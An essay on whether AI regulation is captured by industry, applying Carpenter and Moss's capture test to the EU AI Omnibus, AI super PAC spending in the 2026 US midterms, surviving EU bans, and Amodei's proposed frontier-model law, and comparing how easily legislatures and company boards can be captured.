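Stories about capture are easy to tell and hard to prove. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. Olney thought that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while hardly supervising anyone. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer expected. They want anyone who alleges capture to provide:

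- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A company has not captured a rule merely by benefiting from it. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on workplace cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the limits may have lasted because of inertia, the many vetoes in American politics or broad public support. A law's survival for decades does not by itself show whether it protects the public, established firms or both.

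Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests make a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with it than with nothing. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that weak capture affects most, perhaps all, regulation and that strong capture is far less common. Finding some capture is therefore more often a reason to repair a law than to repeal it.

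The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. Engstrom (2013) warns that people can present virtually any policy as serving it. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests checking whether officials have departed from statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. This works well for detecting a captured agency, but it can't detect a captured legislature, because the statute used as the standard may itself be a product of capture.

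### Who pressed for the AI Omnibus

We can avoid this difficulty in the EU by comparing two versions of the same law. If the AI Act of 2024 represents the public interest, the AI Omnibus moved policy away from it by postponing and softening several duties. The Omnibus also moved policy towards companies' interests by giving them more time and less paperwork.

EDRi and its partners provide evidence of intent and action. They report that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry, did not properly use the AI Act's own advisory forum and published no robust impact assessment. Industry and the German government pressed hard for looser treatment of AI in industrial products, with support from some members of the European Parliament. Machinery became the most contested issue in the final negotiations, and legislators removed it from the Act's direct scope.

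The coalition argues more broadly that putting a law into practice has become "a de facto second legislative arena". Companies first describe a safeguard as a burden, then ask for "targeted" simplification, and then push for delays, exemptions and weaker oversight. A company that opposed a duty and lost the vote in 2024 could try again before the duty applied. The people the law protects find lobbying at this stage harder, because a job applicant whom biased software will reject in 2027 doesn't know it yet, and no association represents such people.

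This is good evidence of pressure, but it does not show how much the pressure achieved. EDRi and its partners campaigned against the Omnibus, so they are not neutral sources. The missing standards and authorities also gave legislators a reason for delay that did not depend on lobbying, even if companies were glad to use it. Germany's role is hard to classify too, because a government that defends its machine builders may be doing what those companies want or representing the voters who work for them.

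Legislators also rejected some of what industry wanted. They refused to exempt whole groups of products, such as toys and medical devices, from the Act's main rules. They kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires certain deployers to consider how a high-risk system could harm people's rights. EDRi reports that industry had pressed for it to be removed or replaced. Deployers may now refer to parts of a data protection assessment instead of repeating them, and the coalition fears that some will treat this as a shortcut.

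The Omnibus does not look like an attempt to shut out small rivals. It gave relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million, which helps them compete with larger firms. This fits Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He noted that the smallest American refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%.

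By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the Omnibus is plausibly a case of weak capture. The delayed Act should still protect people better than no Act, so the Omnibus doesn't show that the EU was wrong to legislate. But industry may have weakened the Act before the Omnibus. The original negotiations produced a rule that lets providers judge for themselves whether a listed system is high-risk, which EDRi and its partners call "a huge victory for industry lobbyists".

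### Money for lobbyists and elections

Lobbying budgets are a rough measure of how much companies think legislation is worth. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, put the digital industry's annual lobbying spending in Brussels at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers every digital law, not just the AI Act. In Washington, OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000.

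The sums in American elections are much larger. Most of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, got much of its money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. Public First followed a few months later to counter it and says it supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections.

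The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". One result isn't enough to tell whether the money defeated him, but a state legislator considering a similar law now has to take into account that they may face a very expensive campaign.

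The networks then became more cautious. Voters were angry about data centers and worried about their jobs, and by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest of those bets lost in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Chow (2026) also finds in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories.

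White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs together. The side these groups backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November. Across those twelve races, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures are limited evidence about AI, because roughly $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry.

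Losing the close races may also matter less than it seems. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (2026) explains that crypto groups give smaller sums to candidates who are certain to win. This rewards loyal politicians and makes the groups look unbeatable. Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats before the November election, so some members of the next Congress will have reason to be grateful to it.

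This spending is strong evidence of intent and action, but so far there is little sign of the policy shift that Carpenter and Moss also require to call something capture. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and the main bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws alone. The two networks also want different things, and it makes little sense to speak of "the industry" capturing Congress when its largest companies are funding opposite sides.

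### Bans that cost powerful companies little

In 2026, legislators kept all the bans in Article 5 and added two, which looks like the best evidence against the claim that binding law moves capture to legislatures. But this evidence is weaker if the bans survived because they cost powerful companies very little, since nobody would then have pushed seriously to remove them.

If this is right, legislators should keep rules that are cheap for large firms and weaken those that are expensive.

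| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on social scoring | Very few companies | Kept it |
| EU ban on emotion recognition at work | Sellers and users of one type of software | Kept it |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | Nudifier sites, and makers of general image tools that need better filters | Added it in 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties | Companies in many industries | Postponed them |
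| Colorado's duty of care | Companies that use AI for important decisions, and their suppliers | Replaced it before it applied |
| New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | The largest AI developers | Removed it before it applied |

Most of the table fits the explanation. So does the behavior of governments, which negotiated exceptions to the bans that would have restricted their own police and intelligence services.

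The ban on intimate images fits less well, because it could have serious consequences for xAI, whose owner is very rich. Still, leading companies already blocked many such requests, so the ban probably added only a modest burden for them. The Senate's rejection of a moratorium that would have overridden state laws is a clearer counterexample, since developers had much to gain from it.

The explanation can also become circular, because one can always say that a ban that survived must have been cheap and that one legislators weakened must have been expensive. Carpenter and Moss quote a similar warning from the economist Roger Noll that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". A fair test would estimate each rule's cost before the vote, for example from companies' compliance budgets, and check which rules legislators weakened.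 Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

The ban's low cost is also hard to separate from public disgust. Few respectable companies want to sell social scores because most people find the idea repellent, so the ban is both cheap and popular. Separating the two would require a ban that has become expensive. Suppose a large software company adds a feature to its video meetings that detects when participants are bored, and employers outside the EU pay billions for it. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work would then cost a powerful company a lot of money. If legislators still kept the ban, that would be much better evidence that a statute can resist capture than the ban's survival in 2026.

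### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge of capture

The complaint about the Omnibus is that companies weakened the rules. Critics of Amodei accuse him of the opposite, of seeking strict rules that would shut out competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledges that his calls for regulation have brought accusations of regulatory capture. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law for the most advanced models:

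- Developers would assess the risks of every such model from the start of training or internal use, not only before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.
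- A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

In a newsletter on the plan, Michael Parekh writes that the power to block training, combined with the ability thresholds, comes close to a license to train. He adds that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can make every company comply.

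David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." A fixed cost doesn't shrink with the size of the business. If testing and evaluators cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends 25%.

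Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* notes that leading models take about 10²⁷, so the rules could reach developers who use a hundredth as much computing power.

A revenue threshold would meet much of this objection, and California already has one for its main duties. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, also favors revenue thresholds and complains that many other kinds fail to exempt small companies. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. A law that exempts every small company will miss some of these models. Amodei's ability thresholds are a reasonable compromise in principle because they would leave a harmless specialized model alone regardless of who made it, though someone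 would still have to pay to establish that it was harmless.

In an August post on X, Amodei rejected as a "false choice" the idea that society must choose between regulating AI, which would concentrate it in a few hands, and distributing it widely. He pointed out that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

A good rule can also favor large firms. Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established drug companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and many smaller banks left the market. Few people conclude from the drug example that companies should sell untested drugs. Sacks could therefore be right about who would gain from Amodei's plan, but that would not show that the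 plan is bad.

Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue after they are harmed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. This avoids the cost of an approval system and gives companies a reason to be careful. It works less well for the disasters that worry Amodei, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

The test from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* cannot yet show that Amodei is guilty of capture, because there is no law and so no shift in policy to examine. His support for stricter state laws is also some evidence against it, since a large company usually prefers a single national rule. But a patchwork of state laws is harder on small companies too, so a determined critic could treat his support as evidence of capture. The plan's effect on Anthropic is also ambiguous. An agency would probably stop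 the leading developer first, but if every company has to wait 90 days between models, the leader can stay ahead more easily.

Some of Amodei's critics want more government control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter about the same essay, he objects to Amodei's comparison between bank supervisors and evaluators such as METR. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection by giving government agencies the power to stop a model.

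There is little sign that Amodei has captured the federal government. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new federal AI laws.

### Is a legislature harder to capture than a board?

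The claim that law only moves capture depends on legislatures being as easy to influence as company boards. The two differ in several ways that matter to lobbyists.

| | Legislature | Company board |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Publishes bills and votes, though negotiators often meet in private | Usually meets in private and publishes the new policy, if anything |
| Consents needed | Two chambers and a president in the United States; Commission, Parliament and Council in the EU | Usually one body, or management alone |
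| Organized opposition | Rival parties, other industries, unions, states and campaign groups | Staff, customers and investors, most of whom have no vote on the policy |
| Review by courts | Courts can strike down laws that violate a constitution or treaty | Courts rarely stop a company from dropping a voluntary promise |

Requiring more bodies to approve a change helps protect a rule only if those bodies sometimes disagree. Suppose a proposal to weaken a rule needs approval from three bodies, and each has a one-in-two chance of approving it. If they decide independently, the proposal passes one time in eight. If all three listen to the same advisers and respond to the same headlines, it passes close to half the time, almost as often as if only one body had to approve it. The speed of the Omnibus suggests that the three EU institutions did not decide very independently in that case.

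Organized opposition probably makes a bigger difference. Stigler himself observed that politics "automatically admits powerful outsiders to the industry's councils" and that its procedures are slow and costly for companies. Campaign groups were able to read the Commission's proposal to abolish the public register for systems that providers consider low-risk, organize against it and help save the register. Nobody outside Anthropic had a similar chance before the company dropped its promise to pause training. Employees can protest, but management can ignore them, as Google's did in 2026.

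A legislature is usually harder to capture than a board, but capturing it does more harm. A company that persuades its own board to drop a safeguard weakens only its own rules, and its competitors can keep theirs. A company that persuades Congress to override state laws weakens the rules for everyone in the country, and one that persuades lawmakers to require an expensive license can use the government's power against its rivals. A company's promises have no power over others, which makes them a weak limit on AI but also less dangerous when captured.
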